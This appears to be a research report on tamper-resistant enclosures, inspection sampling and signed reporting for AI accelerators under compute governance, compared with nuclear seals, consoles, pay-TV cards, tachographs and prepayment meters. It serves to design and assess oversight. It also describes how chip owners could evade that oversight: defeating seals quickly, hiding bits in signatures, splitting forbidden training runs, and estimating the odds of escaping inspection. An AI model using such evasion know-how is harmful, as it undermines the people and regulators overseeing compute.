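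Tamper resistance only slows an attacker, and an owner has years to keep trying. Marks that reveal tampering cost little, though someone has to inspect the device to find them. A device that responds to tampering by itself doesn't need an inspector, but its sensors always need power, and a false alarm ruins a working machine.

Erasing a key protects only the key and whatever it encrypts, so an AI chip such as a GPU can still multiply numbers afterwards. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) therefore recommends different responses for different aims. A device that guards confidential data should erase the data. A device that enforces a rule about future work should permanently disable the accelerator before the owner can reach the part that enforces the rule.

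### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

The US government grades this kind of protection for cryptographic modules, which are devices that store keys and compute with them. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), or FIPS 140-3, sets four levels and leaves most of the detail to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. The cryptography is the same at every level, according to the newest edition of that standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025). AMD's *Physical Security* (2024) summarizes how the physical requirements rise:

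| Level | Physical requirement | Effect on an owner who opens the module |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts with a standard protective coating | None |
| 2 | Tamper-evident material, opaque enough to hide the internals | Leaves a mark |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that resists probing through its openings and erases unprotected secrets when somebody opens a cover or door | Delays the owner, leaves a mark, and triggers erasure at the covers and doors |
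| 4 | Detection and response across the whole enclosure, with protection against abnormal conditions and induced faults | Triggers erasure wherever the owner breaks in |

At Level 3 the maker can either build in protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages or pass tests that show the module stays secure under them. Level 4 requires the built-in protection, and it is the only level that deals with an owner who breaks through the module's wall instead of opening its door.

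NIST wrote the standard for sensitive but unclassified information, and its examples of attackers are hackers, political activists and economic competitors, not states. The standard also makes the operator of a module responsible for ensuring that the module's security is sufficient. A bank can accept that responsibility because it wants its keys kept safe. But when a regulator wants to check the operator, the same clause makes the operator responsible for protecting evidence that could be used against it.

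Few products reach Level 4, the top level. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Certificates issued under the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, have since moved to a historical list, according to Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?*, and NIST tells agencies not to buy from that list. *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments*, from the vendor Utimaco, describes a module on its way to Level 4 under the current version, with a foil that triggers erasure when it detects mechanical or chemical intrusion.

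### The IBM 4758

IBM's 4758, a plug-in card from the late 1990s, was the first device to earn Level 4, under the original FIPS 140-1. Banks used it to process customers' PINs without letting their own staff see the keys.

IBM built a card that held a small computer, with its own processor, memory and encryption circuits, inside a sealed metal case. Under the metal, a flexible sheet with a fine pattern of conductors wrapped the whole circuit board, and resin filled the gaps. Monitoring circuits checked the conductors for any break or change, and other sensors detected abnormal temperature, voltage and radiation. The card kept its secrets in memory that lost its contents without power, and batteries powered that memory and the sensors when the host computer was off. If a sensor tripped, the card erased the memory and never worked again.

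A card also erased itself when its batteries ran out, which affected honest customers. This was a nuisance for a bank with a spare card and a backup of its keys, but a data centre with 10,000 such devices would need a maintenance schedule just for the batteries.

Petrie and Aarne mention in a footnote that researchers broke an older IBM coprocessor. They are referring to work on the 4758 in 2001 by Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge, who exploited a flaw in the banking software that IBM supplied with the card. Bond and Clayton never opened the card, so their attack does not show that its enclosure failed. The attack exposed the bank's keys and required brief access of the kind a trusted bank employee has, about 1,000 dollars of equipment and roughly two days of computing. IBM corrected the software a few months later.

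The case matters for AI chips because any sealed device has to accept commands from its owner. A mistake in how it handles them is a class break, which works on every device of the same design, and the sensors in the enclosure wouldn't detect its use. The enclosures themselves have a better public record. Petrie and Aarne know of no published break of the Level 4 devices now on sale, though they are unsure how well these would hold up against a state.

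### Heat, cooling, links and repairs

IBM's 4758 fitted a standard PCI slot, which supplies up to 25 watts, and IBM's later modules are still plug-in cards that draw a few tens of watts at most. NVIDIA's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts, about 48 times the slot's limit, and press reports put the newer Rubin chips at around 1,800 to 2,300 watts. A 25-watt card can shed its heat through resin and a metal case, but an AI chip wrapped the same way would soon overheat.

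The designer can put the protective boundary between the chip and its cooler or outside both. A layer between them has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If the boundary goes outside, heat has to cross it. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path inside, with a radio signal checking that the foam's shape hasn't changed. Published tests of one such sensor covered only metal probes. For liquid cooling, the coolant could stay in a closed loop within the enclosure and release its heat through the wall. This avoids holes for the coolant, though any pump inside would be one more part that nobody could replace.

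An accelerator also exchanges far more data with the outside than a bank's security card does, and all of it must be encrypted to keep the owner from reading or altering it. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimated how much of an H100's computing power this encryption would use.

| Link that crosses the boundary | Data rate | Share of the chip's computing power needed for encryption |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe, to the host and the wider network | 128 GB per second | About 0.5% |
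| NVLink, to other GPUs | 900 GB per second | About 3% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3,000 GB per second | About 11% |

The memory should therefore stay inside the boundary, where it already is if the boundary is the GPU's package. Dedicated encryption circuits could reduce the other two overheads.

Repairs are harder to design around. Petrie and Aarne note that Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or nearly nine times a day. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. Some such problems require a technician to open a server, but an enclosure is safest if nobody ever opens it. One remedy is to seal in more accelerators than the system needs, so that it can keep running when a few fail. This works better for NVIDIA's racks, where central switches connect the GPUs, than for Google's grid of chips, where one failure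 disrupts the routes between the others.

### A guarantee processor behind the wall

Petrie, Aarne and their co-authors want to seal the guarantee processor in with each AI chip, in a design they call the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. In the stronger version, the processor is an "interlock" on the only route by which data and instructions reach the accelerator, so it can inspect and block them without relying on what the accelerator reports about itself. Petrie and Aarne favour building it into the network card, because all traffic to other servers already goes through that card and outside firms can make one.

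The guarantee processor can be small. It might spot-check the accelerator's arithmetic by repeating the work of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip. Rival states might not trust a processor from any single factory, so one option is to install three from different makers and act on the majority result.

Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper sensors separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the response remotely. If the enclosure detects an intrusion, it wipes the signing key and can also permanently disable the accelerator, for example by blowing many tiny fuses that the chip needs intact. Each accelerator could send a regular signal that all is well, so that a missing signal prompts an investigation.

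One variation needs no battery because the enclosure's wall would be a physical unclonable function, with the key derived from the electrical properties of a mesh embedded in it. Damaging the mesh would change those properties and destroy the key, even with the power off. But deriving a key might take seconds, and a response to an active intrusion may need to come within milliseconds. Destroying the key would stop the chip only if the key protected something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware. An owner who obtained one readable copy of that firmware, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, could unlock every chip.

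The design also faces a conflict between security and trust. Makers of the best modules publish little about their defences because secrecy makes attacks harder. Rival states would insist on an open design, which would show every attacker how the defences work. Petrie and Aarne accept that a state could probably defeat today's best enclosures and say that nobody can easily estimate the cost per device. The value of an enclosure depends on that cost. At 10 dollars per device, an enclosure would barely slow a state down, whereas at 30,000 dollars, unlocking an AI chip would cost about as much as buying one.

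### How long an enclosure would take to build

Published estimates of the development time differ mainly in how deeply the designer builds the protection into the chip.

| Approach | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure fitted to existing accelerators | 1 to 3 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| Full system from an outside developer, if it fits existing hardware easily | 2 to 4 years | Petrie and Aarne |
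| Protection built into new chips, until they displace older ones at the frontier | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| On-chip mechanisms from the leading chip firms, until widespread | 5.5 to 8 years | CNAS, relayed by Ansari |

The 3.7 to 7.9 years are the sum of one to four years to change the leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier work. If a manufacturer began in late 2026, the process would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, and only options that owners or makers can add to existing hardware could still meet that date.

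They estimate that an outside effort would cost 10 million to 100 million dollars. The labour they list for its separate parts totals roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. The enclosure accounts for 2 to 10 of those person-years, but that is for the least ambitious version, which only reveals tampering.

Early forecasts were too optimistic. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), the memo that launched the idea, predicted compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026 Ansari still classed flexHEG as technically plausible but without a working prototype.

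### Leaving a mark until the next visit

Regular inspection makes the designer's task much easier. Without it, an enclosure has to defeat the owner's attacks for the chip's whole working life. If inspectors come every three months, the enclosure only has to show signs of a break-in at the next visit. Petrie and Aarne expect such an enclosure to need neither a battery nor a way of disabling the chip. Early versions could use seals and round-the-clock cameras, as nuclear monitoring does, provided that the inspectors controlled the cameras.

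Inspectors also don't have to examine every chip. The formula for sampled network records works here too, with p as the share of chips that carry marks of tampering and k as the number examined at random. If the owner has altered 1% of the chips, inspectors who examine 300 have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. At a site with 10,000 GPUs, that sample is 3% of the chips.

The inspectors must choose individual chips rather than whole servers. If they saved time by opening 38 eight-GPU servers and examining all 304 chips inside, an owner who had concentrated the 100 altered chips in 13 servers would have about a two-in-three chance of escaping detection. Choosing 300 individual chips would mean opening about 270 of the site's 1,250 servers, which is far more disruptive.

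The same problem affects the choice of enclosure size. Larger enclosures are quicker to develop because they need less tailoring to each accelerator, but breaking into one frees more GPUs. The table shows how many enclosures inspectors would have to examine for a 95% chance of catching an owner who freed 100 of 10,000 GPUs.

| What each enclosure holds | Enclosures at the site | Enclosures the owner must open | Enclosures to examine |
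|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU | 10,000 | 100 | About 295 (3%) |
| A server with 8 GPUs | 1,250 | 13 | About 256 (20%) |
| A rack with 72 GPUs | 139 | 2 | 108 (78%) |

At rack scale, inspectors might as well examine everything, and 139 racks is a manageable number if checking each one takes only minutes.

An owner could alter fewer chips to lower the risk at each visit, but the forbidden work would then take longer. Take Gloria Z's figures again, with 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip and MIRI's threshold of 10²⁴ operations. With n altered chips, the owner needs about 11,600 / n days, during which quarterly inspectors come about 127 / n times. Each altered chip has a 3% chance of being in the sample, so one visit misses them all with a probability of about 0.97ⁿ. Over the whole run, the chance of escaping is

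(0.97ⁿ)^(127 / n) = 0.97¹²⁷ ≈ 2%

The result does not depend on how many chips the owner alters. An owner who alters more than 127 chips could finish before the first visit, but the marks would still be there when the inspectors came. At a site with 100,000 GPUs, the inspectors would need to examine 3,000 chips a visit to get the same result, because if they examined 300, each altered chip would have only a 0.3% chance of being selected.

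These figures assume that the owner can't remove altered chips before a visit. Inspectors therefore have to draw their sample from a register and count any chip the owner reports lost as a finding. The figures also assume that examining a chip is cheap. If inspectors had to destroy each chip to examine its silicon, a sample of 300 chips at $30,000 each would cost $9 million per visit. They would probably check the seals on all 300 and take only a few chips apart.

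### The covert owner and the open one

The cost example for 10,000 chips assumed a 20% chance that all of them would be confiscated, an expected loss of 60 million dollars. At a 95% chance, the expected loss rises to 285 million, compared with 10 million for the labour of altering every chip. A company that stays within reach of the courts would have to value the forbidden model very highly to accept that risk. It would also have to keep its staff quiet, a problem Petrie and Aarne compare to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which involved dozens of employees.

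Tamper evidence and inspection don't stop an owner who no longer minds being caught. In December 2002, North Korea cut the seals and disabled the cameras that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had installed at its Yongbyon nuclear site. It expelled the inspectors at the end of that month and tested a nuclear weapon less than four years later. The seals worked as intended, since the world knew at once that the country had broken its commitments, but they could not keep the reactor from restarting.

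Other governments may use such a warning to impose sanctions or prepare a response, and its value depends on how much time they have. A state that broke its seals on 10,000 unmodified GPUs could reach MIRI's threshold in just over a day. For such a state, inspection has to be combined with hardware that stops working by itself, for example when a licence expires that the authority renews only after a successful visit. The licence check then needs the full protection against tampering that inspection was supposed to make unnecessary.

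Physical inspection is the only verification method in Ansari's survey that he rates as deployable now. He also cites a framework for auditing AI developers whose highest level adds short-notice visits, destructive testing of hardware samples and monitoring for active deception. The framework describes that level as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Ordinary visits could therefore begin soon, but an inspectorate able to catch a determined state would take longer to build.

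### Seals in nuclear safeguards

The IAEA has relied on seals for decades to show whether anyone has opened a container or piece of equipment between inspections. Its traditional metal seal is a small cap closed over the ends of a wire. Technicians photograph the random scratches inside each cap before issuing it. An inspector later cuts the seal off and returns it to headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare the scratches with the photograph. Newer electronic seals monitor a loop of optical fibre and record the time of each opening.

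The agency times its visits according to how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. It aims to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. For AI chips, the equivalent would be the time an owner needs to complete a forbidden run with the number of chips it could plausibly free.

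Roger Johnston led teams that tested seals at two US national laboratories, Los Alamos and then Argonne. He reported that, across 244 kinds of seal, including some used in nuclear safeguards, one practised person with simple tools needed 1.4 minutes on average to defeat a seal, and the median was under a minute. A defeat meant opening the seal and leaving it, or a replacement, in a state that the normal inspection would accept. Johnston also found that most of the weaknesses had inexpensive remedies, provided that the inspectors knew what to look for.

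Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that some older seals are breakable, but argue that an owner could hardly break the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without detection. Johnston's average of 1.4 minutes to defeat a seal makes that doubtful for seals alone, since one person could defeat 10,000 in about 233 hours, or six working weeks. The argument is stronger when the owner must also alter the chips, because that takes longer and all of the work would have to escape cameras controlled by the inspectors.

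If inspectors sometimes overlook altered chips, recognising each one they examine with probability q, the chance of finding at least one becomes 1 − (1 − pq)ᵏ. The table applies this formula to a site where the owner has altered 1% of the chips.

| Chance of recognising an altered chip | Chance of finding one among 300 | Chips to examine for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 50% | 78% | 598 |
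| 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

Even these figures may overstate how well a weak seal works. They are based on the assumption that each examination is a separate chance to detect tampering, but an owner who has perfected a way to fool the test will probably fool it every time, however many chips inspectors examine. Inspectors therefore do better with several kinds of seal, and with methods that the owner has not had the chance to practise against.

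### Instruments on the other side's soil

Seals show whether a container was opened, but some treaties need instruments that send data continuously from the inspected country. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, worked on this problem for a nuclear test ban and described the results in *How to Insure That Data Acquired to Verify Treaty Compliance Are Trustworthy* (1988). One country, the monitor, would place earthquake sensors in boreholes in another country, the host. The monitor feared that the host would alter the data, and the host feared that the monitor would use the sensors to send out other information.

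Encrypting the instrument's data with the monitor's secret key would satisfy only the monitor, because the host couldn't read what was leaving its territory. The instrument could instead send its readings unencrypted and attach a code, computed with the secret key, that would let the monitor detect changes. But the code looks random to the host, so it could carry a hidden message. A public-key signature would let the host check every message. If the monitor held the signing key, though, it could forge evidence of a violation, and a neutral country would have no way to tell it was forged.

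Simmons's solution chains authentication steps supplied by different parties, so each party has to trust only the part it contributed. Everyone can read all the data at any time, and nobody can forge a message without the cooperation of all the others. A chip's report could work the same way, with one signature from a module the verifier supplied and another from a module the host supplied.

Hidden messages were a realistic concern. Simmons later recounted a plan from the late 1970s to move 100 American missiles among 1,000 silos, with sensors that would let the Soviet Union count the missiles without learning where they were. He found that the proposed authentication method could carry about ten hidden bits in each message. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 silos, so a single message could have revealed a missile's position.

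An AI developer would worry about reports leaking model weights or training methods. Ten bits of either are worth little, but thousands of chips sending regular reports over years could leak much more. Many signature methods include a fresh random number each time, which could be used to hide leaked data. A method that allows only one valid signature for each report prevents this, although the timing of the reports could still carry a little information. For incoming licences, Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction.

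Simmons assumed that the sensors were intact and considered only what might happen to their data. That was reasonable for a sealed package deep in a borehole, because an earthquake sensor would register anyone digging towards it. Technicians handle the servers in a data centre every week, so a monitoring device there would have to distinguish their work from an intrusion.

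## Earlier devices built to resist their owners

Treaty instruments are few, and inspectors know where each one is, but some companies have sold millions of devices that they expected customers to attack. Game consoles, film players and pay-television cards protect a company's revenue from whoever holds the device. A tachograph, which records a lorry's speed and its driver's working hours, protects other road users from haulage firms that want their drivers to work longer than the law allows.

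### Game consoles

Console makers earn much of their money from games, so they try to stop owners from playing copied ones. In the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019), a security engineer on Microsoft's Xbox team, said that hackers had enabled piracy on every console since the first Atari.

Microsoft's first Xbox, from 2001, kept a secret piece of start-up code inside one chip and sent it unencrypted to the processor over a very fast connection. Andrew Huang, then a graduate student, recorded the code with simple hardware he built himself. TEE.fail later disproved a similar assumption about servers, that memory signals are too fast to record cheaply.

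Microsoft designed the Xbox One, which went on sale in 2013, for an attacker who owned the machine and could open it. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), which summarises a version of Chen's talk, contrasts this with securing a PC, where an engineer can assume that the job is to protect the owner from outsiders. It compares securing a console to building a nuclear shelter on hostile territory that anyone with the right key can still enter easily.

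RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, describes how Microsoft prepared for some of its defences to fail. Microsoft signed and protected each layer of software separately and tied the layers to encryption keys that changed over time, so someone who broke one version couldn't decrypt or run later updates and games. The exception was the boot ROM, the read-only code that the console's security processor runs first.

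When Chen spoke in 2019, the Xbox One had lasted almost six years. He said the same of Sony's PlayStation 4, although hackers had by then run copied games on PlayStation 4s with older firmware. The Xbox One lasted more than 12 years, until the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a successful attack on its boot ROM in early 2026. The attack required physical access and worked by disturbing the chip's supply voltage.

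TechSpot's *Hacker unveils exploit cracks unbreakable Xbox One silicon* (2026) calls this the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. The evidence is good, because a named researcher explained his method to a specialist audience for an hour, but it is still one researcher's demonstration. Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived Xbox One Receives Its First Major Hack* (2026) relies on the talk and a video about it, and hedges its technical summary with "from what we can gather". The evidence would be stronger if another laboratory repeated the hack or Microsoft acknowledged it.

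Microsoft can't correct read-only code in consoles it has already sold, but TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) reports that the attack is limited to the original model and impractical for widespread use. Microsoft had already built protection against this type of attack into the 2017 Xbox One X, according to Weston's *Hardening With Hardware* (2018). His slides quote an old rule of computer security, that a computer is no longer yours if a bad guy has unrestricted physical access to it, and add "We aspire to do more".

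The Xbox One's security lasted 12 years partly because people had little to gain by breaking it. From 2016, owners could pay a small fee to run their own software on an ordinary console, which removed one reason for hobbyists to attack it. Many of its games were also available on PCs.

### Ultra HD films on PCs

Film studios had less control over PCs than Microsoft had over its console, because a PC's owner chooses the operating system and can inspect any ordinary program. When Ultra HD Blu-ray discs became playable on PCs in 2017, the licensing rules required the player software to handle its decryption keys inside SGX. Like a verifier in AI governance, the studios depended on a TEE inside a machine that belonged to the adversary.

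In 2022 researchers, including several who later worked on TEE.fail, examined CyberLink's PowerDVD player. Intel had published fixes for known flaws in SGX, but the fixes usually reached a PC through its manufacturer, and many owners never installed them. CyberLink could refuse to serve unpatched PCs and lose paying customers, or serve them despite the flaws. It served them, and the researchers defeated the player's protection. A regulator that insists on current firmware would face the same conflict, although it could order owners to update, which CyberLink could not.

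Intel then dropped SGX, which the studios relied on, from its consumer processors, starting with the eleventh generation in 2020, but kept it in its server processors. CyberLink advised customers who wanted to watch their discs to keep their older processors. A verifier that depends on a feature in a commercial chip also risks losing it unless a law or contract obliges the maker to keep it.

Copied Ultra HD films had appeared online by the end of 2017, so the protection had failed at its main purpose long before the researchers examined the player. Once somebody has made one good copy of a film, nobody else needs to break the protection. Film protection is therefore a poor guide to AI chips in general, because freeing one chip does not free the others without a class break. It is a better guide to protecting model weights, which can be copied like a film.

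### Pay-television cards

A satellite broadcaster sends the same scrambled signal to every home. Kuhn's *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems* describes hybrid systems in which the broadcaster also sends encrypted "control words" that unscramble the picture, and a smartcard in the subscriber's receiver manages the subscription. A subscriber who forges a card can watch without paying, and a pirate can sell forged cards to others.

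In 1996, the computer scientists Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn reviewed devices built to resist their owners in *Tamper Resistance* and concluded that attackers routinely broke smartcards. They also found a weakness in a processor that a government signals agency had described as the most secure one generally available.

Kuhn's presentation of the paper sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations, according to USENIX's report *Tamper Resistance*. Ansari's more recent ranking of threats to AI chips looks similar but has no tier for insiders. A large chip owner could fit all three of Kuhn's categories by hiring the maker's former engineers.

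Keeping a weak design in service was expensive for the British broadcaster BSkyB. Anderson reports in *On the Security of Digital Tachographs* (1998) that pirates forced BSkyB to replace all its cards about once a year, each time with more expensive protection, and the pirates had so far kept up. The research department of BSkyB's technology supplier grew from 60 to 200 people in four years, and at the trial of a card forger BSkyB put its losses from forgery at 30 million pounds. The laboratory equipment for a professional attack cost about 150,000 ecus (the unit that became the euro), and less second-hand.

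Most of these attacks targeted cards that shared a secret, so breaking one card let pirates forge cards for a mass market. Anderson found that attacks were not widespread on the SIM cards in mobile phones, which each hold only one customer's secret. Motive also mattered, as Anderson explained in another talk, because phone customers have no real reason to break into their own SIM, whereas in pay television the two sides distrust each other.

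By 1998, according to Anderson, the industry agreed that tamper resistance can add value but will eventually fail, so designers should plan for recovery from the start. A new generation of American postage meters, for example, combined a hardened processor with a signed barcode on every envelope, which the post office could check in transit. Makers of digital television receivers added a slot for a larger card that could replace all the unscrambling circuitry if the original design failed.

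### 1,060 tachograph convictions

Engineers have metered equipment on its owner's premises for more than two centuries. Anderson's *Monitoring and Metering* (2020), a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, describes how James Watt licensed his steam-engine patents using a sealed counter on each engine to record its revolutions. Watt's inspectors read the counter periodically to bill the customer.

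The tachograph is the modern device closest to a meter on an AI chip. The law requires most heavy lorries in the European Union to carry one, a government relies on its record, and the firm being checked keeps the device in its own vehicle. Until 2006 most tachographs drew a line on a waxed paper chart. Britain's Department of the Environment, Transport and the Regions paid for Anderson's 1998 study because the EU wanted to replace the charts with smartcards. He used a Vehicle Inspectorate survey of 1,060 convictions, 854 of drivers and 206 of the firms that run the lorries.

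| Method | Drivers | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited weak procedures without tampering | 68% | 71% |
| Interfered with the signal or power supply to the tachograph | 25% | 21% |
| Altered the instrument itself | 5% | 7% |
| Used a hidden radio-controlled device | 5 convictions | 1 conviction |

Most of these offenders did not tamper with the equipment. Among the about 30% who did, between four and five times as many fed the tachograph false inputs as altered it. This counts the hidden devices as false inputs, because they sat on the cable between the gearbox sensor and the tachograph. The proportion of false inputs is higher still if it includes drivers who entered a false name, place or time without tampering.

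The most elaborate procedural fraud was "ghosting". Two drivers swapped lorries halfway through a long route, so that each had charts suggesting he had stopped for the night where the swap took place. The tachographs worked correctly and every chart recorded a real journey, but the charts implied a false account of who had driven where. An AI developer could do something similar by splitting a forbidden training run among several companies or data centres so that each reported an innocent amount of work.

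Conviction figures include only the cheating that inspectors found and could prove. Police who stopped a speeding lorry often couldn't find the hidden device, and the sealed, apparently accurate tachograph contradicted their radar. Anderson heard that these devices were becoming widespread despite the six convictions. Informed people in Britain thought that 5% to 10% of drivers broke the rules persistently and about half did so occasionally.

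Inspectors usually detected tampering from something other than the device, such as a chart that showed an impossibly short distance for the journey. Comparing an AI developer's declared work with its electricity use is the same kind of check. Such checks work only if the record includes detail that the owner didn't think to falsify.

### Signed records and false gearboxes

Digital tachographs addressed several of the old weaknesses. A driver's smartcard holds 28 days of work records and the unit in the lorry holds a year's. Cryptography protects both the records and the signal from the gearbox sensor. In *Monitoring and Metering*, Anderson judges that the change wasn't an improvement overall and that enforcement had needed more attention than technology. Officials thought they detected unrealistic journeys about as often as before but had more trouble finding the tampering devices responsible.

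One of the new defeat devices surrounded the genuine sensor with an imitation gearbox. The sensor correctly measured the false motion and encrypted the result, and the tachograph accepted it. Cryptography applied after the sensor could not have prevented this. In 2009 the EU explicitly banned such devices and required an additional motion sensor in new vehicles from 2012. Since 2019 new vehicles have also recorded their position by satellite at the start and end of each journey and every three hours in between.

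Much of the cheating shifted to driver identity, with drivers borrowing cards from friends who rarely used them or obtaining cards in more than one country. *Haulier faces licence revocation after director admitted tachograph fraud* describes a British case in which a company director repeatedly used a former employee's card while driving in 2025 and 2026. Investigators found the evidence in data stored in the firm's vehicles, but only after receiving intelligence about the firm.

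The changeover from paper charts to digital cards took about 14 years, longer than the working life of a typical lorry. Meanwhile, a dishonest firm could run one old vehicle and one new one and split each driver's hours between a chart and a card. AI chips would go through a similar period in which licensed and unlicensed chips were both in use. Anderson (2007) reported in *Does Bob Go to Jail?* that 15% of European lorries already had digital equipment, against a forecast of 10%. He suspected that firms were upgrading early because the new system was easier to cheat.

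Digital records also lost detail. An experienced inspector could sense that something was wrong with a paper chart, but the digital system mostly reported whether a driver had broken the rules. An attestation report has the same weakness, because it gives an inspector little to be suspicious about beyond whether it matches the expected values.

Digital signatures also caused trouble in court, where judges disliked them because they appeared as long strings of hexadecimal digits on small printed tickets. The police responded by printing each record twice, sealing one copy in a plastic bag for the appeal court, and filling in a logbook. A regulator that wants to punish a chip owner would also need a court to accept a signature as evidence.

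### Recent figures and penalties

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024), which has the latest EU figures found, counts about 3.03 million offences against the rules on drivers' hours and tachographs in 2021 and 2022, up from 2.25 million in the previous two years.

| Type of offence | Share of all offences |
|---|---|
| Missing or faulty records of driving time | 27% |
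| Rest periods | 19% |
| Breaks | 18% |
| Driving time | 14% |
| Recording equipment | 12% |
| Records of other work | 10% |

The 12% for recording equipment combines faults with misuse and manipulation. The roadside figures separate faults from manipulation, and each made up about 6% of offences. In the Netherlands, manipulation and misuse came to 35%, which may reflect what Dutch inspectors look for as much as how common these offences are. These figures can't show whether tampering has declined since 1998, because Anderson's sample consisted of British convictions and the Commission counts every type of offence across 27 countries.

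Authorities checked 4.7% of all working days. They found 3.81 offences per 100 days checked at company premises and 2.11 at the roadside, and the Commission concludes that visits to companies are more efficient. Part of the difference may come from inspectors choosing firms they already suspect. But at an office, inspectors can also compare the tachograph data with delivery notes, fuel records and payrolls, few of which are carried in a lorry. The number of officers trained to analyse digital records has fallen from 20,058 to 17,081.

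Courts have long punished tampering less severely than the law allows. In 1998 the maximum penalty for falsifying a tachograph chart by tampering was a 5,000-pound fine in a lower court or two years in prison in a higher one, according to Hansard (1998), the record of the British Parliament. Anderson reports that courts typically imposed fines of 200 pounds. *Top heavy goods vehicle (HGV) offences for prosecution* (2025) lists 53 British convictions for tachograph and record offences from April to June 2025, with fines averaging 756 pounds and totalling about 40,000 pounds.

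Britain's most effective recent change was a legal power to fine drivers at the roadside for past offences. Foreign drivers used to ignore orders to appear in court months later. *Historical drivers' hours offences* (2019), a post by DVSA, Britain's vehicle inspection agency, explains that since March 2018 its staff have been able to issue roadside fines for offences in the previous 28 days. *Monitoring and Metering* reports that the number of fines rose almost tenfold. Operators can also lose the licence that allows them to run lorries, as the firm in the borrowed-card case did, and this is a much greater threat than a fine.

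### Meters that stop when the credit runs out

Prepayment electricity meters already work much like the proposed operating licences. A customer buys a 20-digit number, an encrypted instruction for one meter to supply a certain amount of electricity. The number doesn't work in any other meter and can't be used twice, and the meter cuts the supply when the credit runs out. Anderson helped design the system for South Africa, and by December 2019 it was in 68 million meters in 98 countries.

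The worst failures came from mistakes that customers discovered by accident. One make of prepayment electricity meter went to maximum credit when the supply voltage fell, and customers learned to lower the voltage deliberately. The designers hadn't specified a test for low voltage, and the company had to withdraw and reprogram 100,000 meters. Criminals also stole vending machines that held the keys for a whole neighbourhood and sold electricity in competition with the utility. The remedy was to change the keys in every local meter. Most sales later moved to a central service.

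Electricity companies don't rely on household meters alone. They compare the electricity sold to about 30 houses with the reading from a separate meter on the cable that feeds them. The comparison is imprecise because customers hoard credit and staff misreport readings, so companies use it mainly to decide where to send investigators. Electricity readings at a data centre could serve the same purpose for chip licences.

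Electronic tags worn by criminal suspects can cause the opposite problem, where someone who didn't tamper is accused of it. In Britain, several men under terrorism restrictions were prosecuted for breaking their tags. In a 2014 case, the operating company said the tag's material did not suffer from fatigue, and the government refused to identify the material. Anderson and a colleague wore the same model, and both tags broke, one on a radiator and the other during a football match. Tests then showed that the plastic does suffer from fatigue, and the court eventually freed the man. Chip owners accused of tampering would need a similar right to have independent experts examine the tamper sensor.

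### How AI chips compare

The table compares these devices with an AI chip under governance, using the same 30,000 dollar chip price as the earlier examples.

| Device | What a cheating owner gains | Contact with the verifier | Replacing a broken design | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox One | Free games | When the owner plays online | Updates, or a new model if the boot ROM fails | Ban from online play |
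| Ultra HD player on a PC | Free films, and copies to share | When the player obtains its keys | Updates that the owner may not install | Copyright law |
| Pay-television card | Free channels, or cards to sell | Broadcast in one direction | New cards, about once a year | Prosecution of forgers |
| Tachograph | Longer working days | Inspection of a small sample | About 14 years | Fines and loss of the operator's licence |
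| Prepayment meter | Free electricity | A new number for each purchase | New keys, or a visit to each meter | Disconnection and prosecution |
| AI chip | Forbidden work on a 30,000-dollar chip | Depends on the scheme | Several years | Fines and refusal of more chips |

Of these examples, the Xbox One's 12 years of resistance are the most likely to give false reassurance about AI chips. All these consumer devices sold in the millions, as AI chips do, but each unit was worth little to an attacker. An attack that needed 1,000 dollars of labour per unit would cost twice the Xbox One's launch price of 499 dollars, but would add only about 3% to the cost of an AI chip.

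The number of units an attacker needs also differs. A hundred modified consoles cost Microsoft almost nothing, so an attack too impractical for widespread use hardly matters to it. In Gloria Z's example, a hundred GPUs were enough for the hidden training run, and all of them could belong to one owner with one workshop.

Makers of consumer devices also find out about successful attacks. Researchers present them at conferences, and pay-television pirates had to sell their cards, so BSkyB could buy and examine one. A state that had broken the security of its own AI chips would have nothing to sell and a strong reason to keep the attack secret. A long period without a known break is therefore weaker evidence of security for an AI chip than for a console.

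Pay television's experience with shared secrets applies well to AI chips, because the danger came from the design of the keys rather than the price of the card. Its method of recovering each year by replacing the cards does not suit AI chips. BSkyB could post every subscriber a new card, but replacing 10,000 AI chips would cost 300 million dollars. A broadcaster can also cut off outdated cards, because it supplies the signal. The prepayment meter is a better model for an AI chip that has to fail closed.

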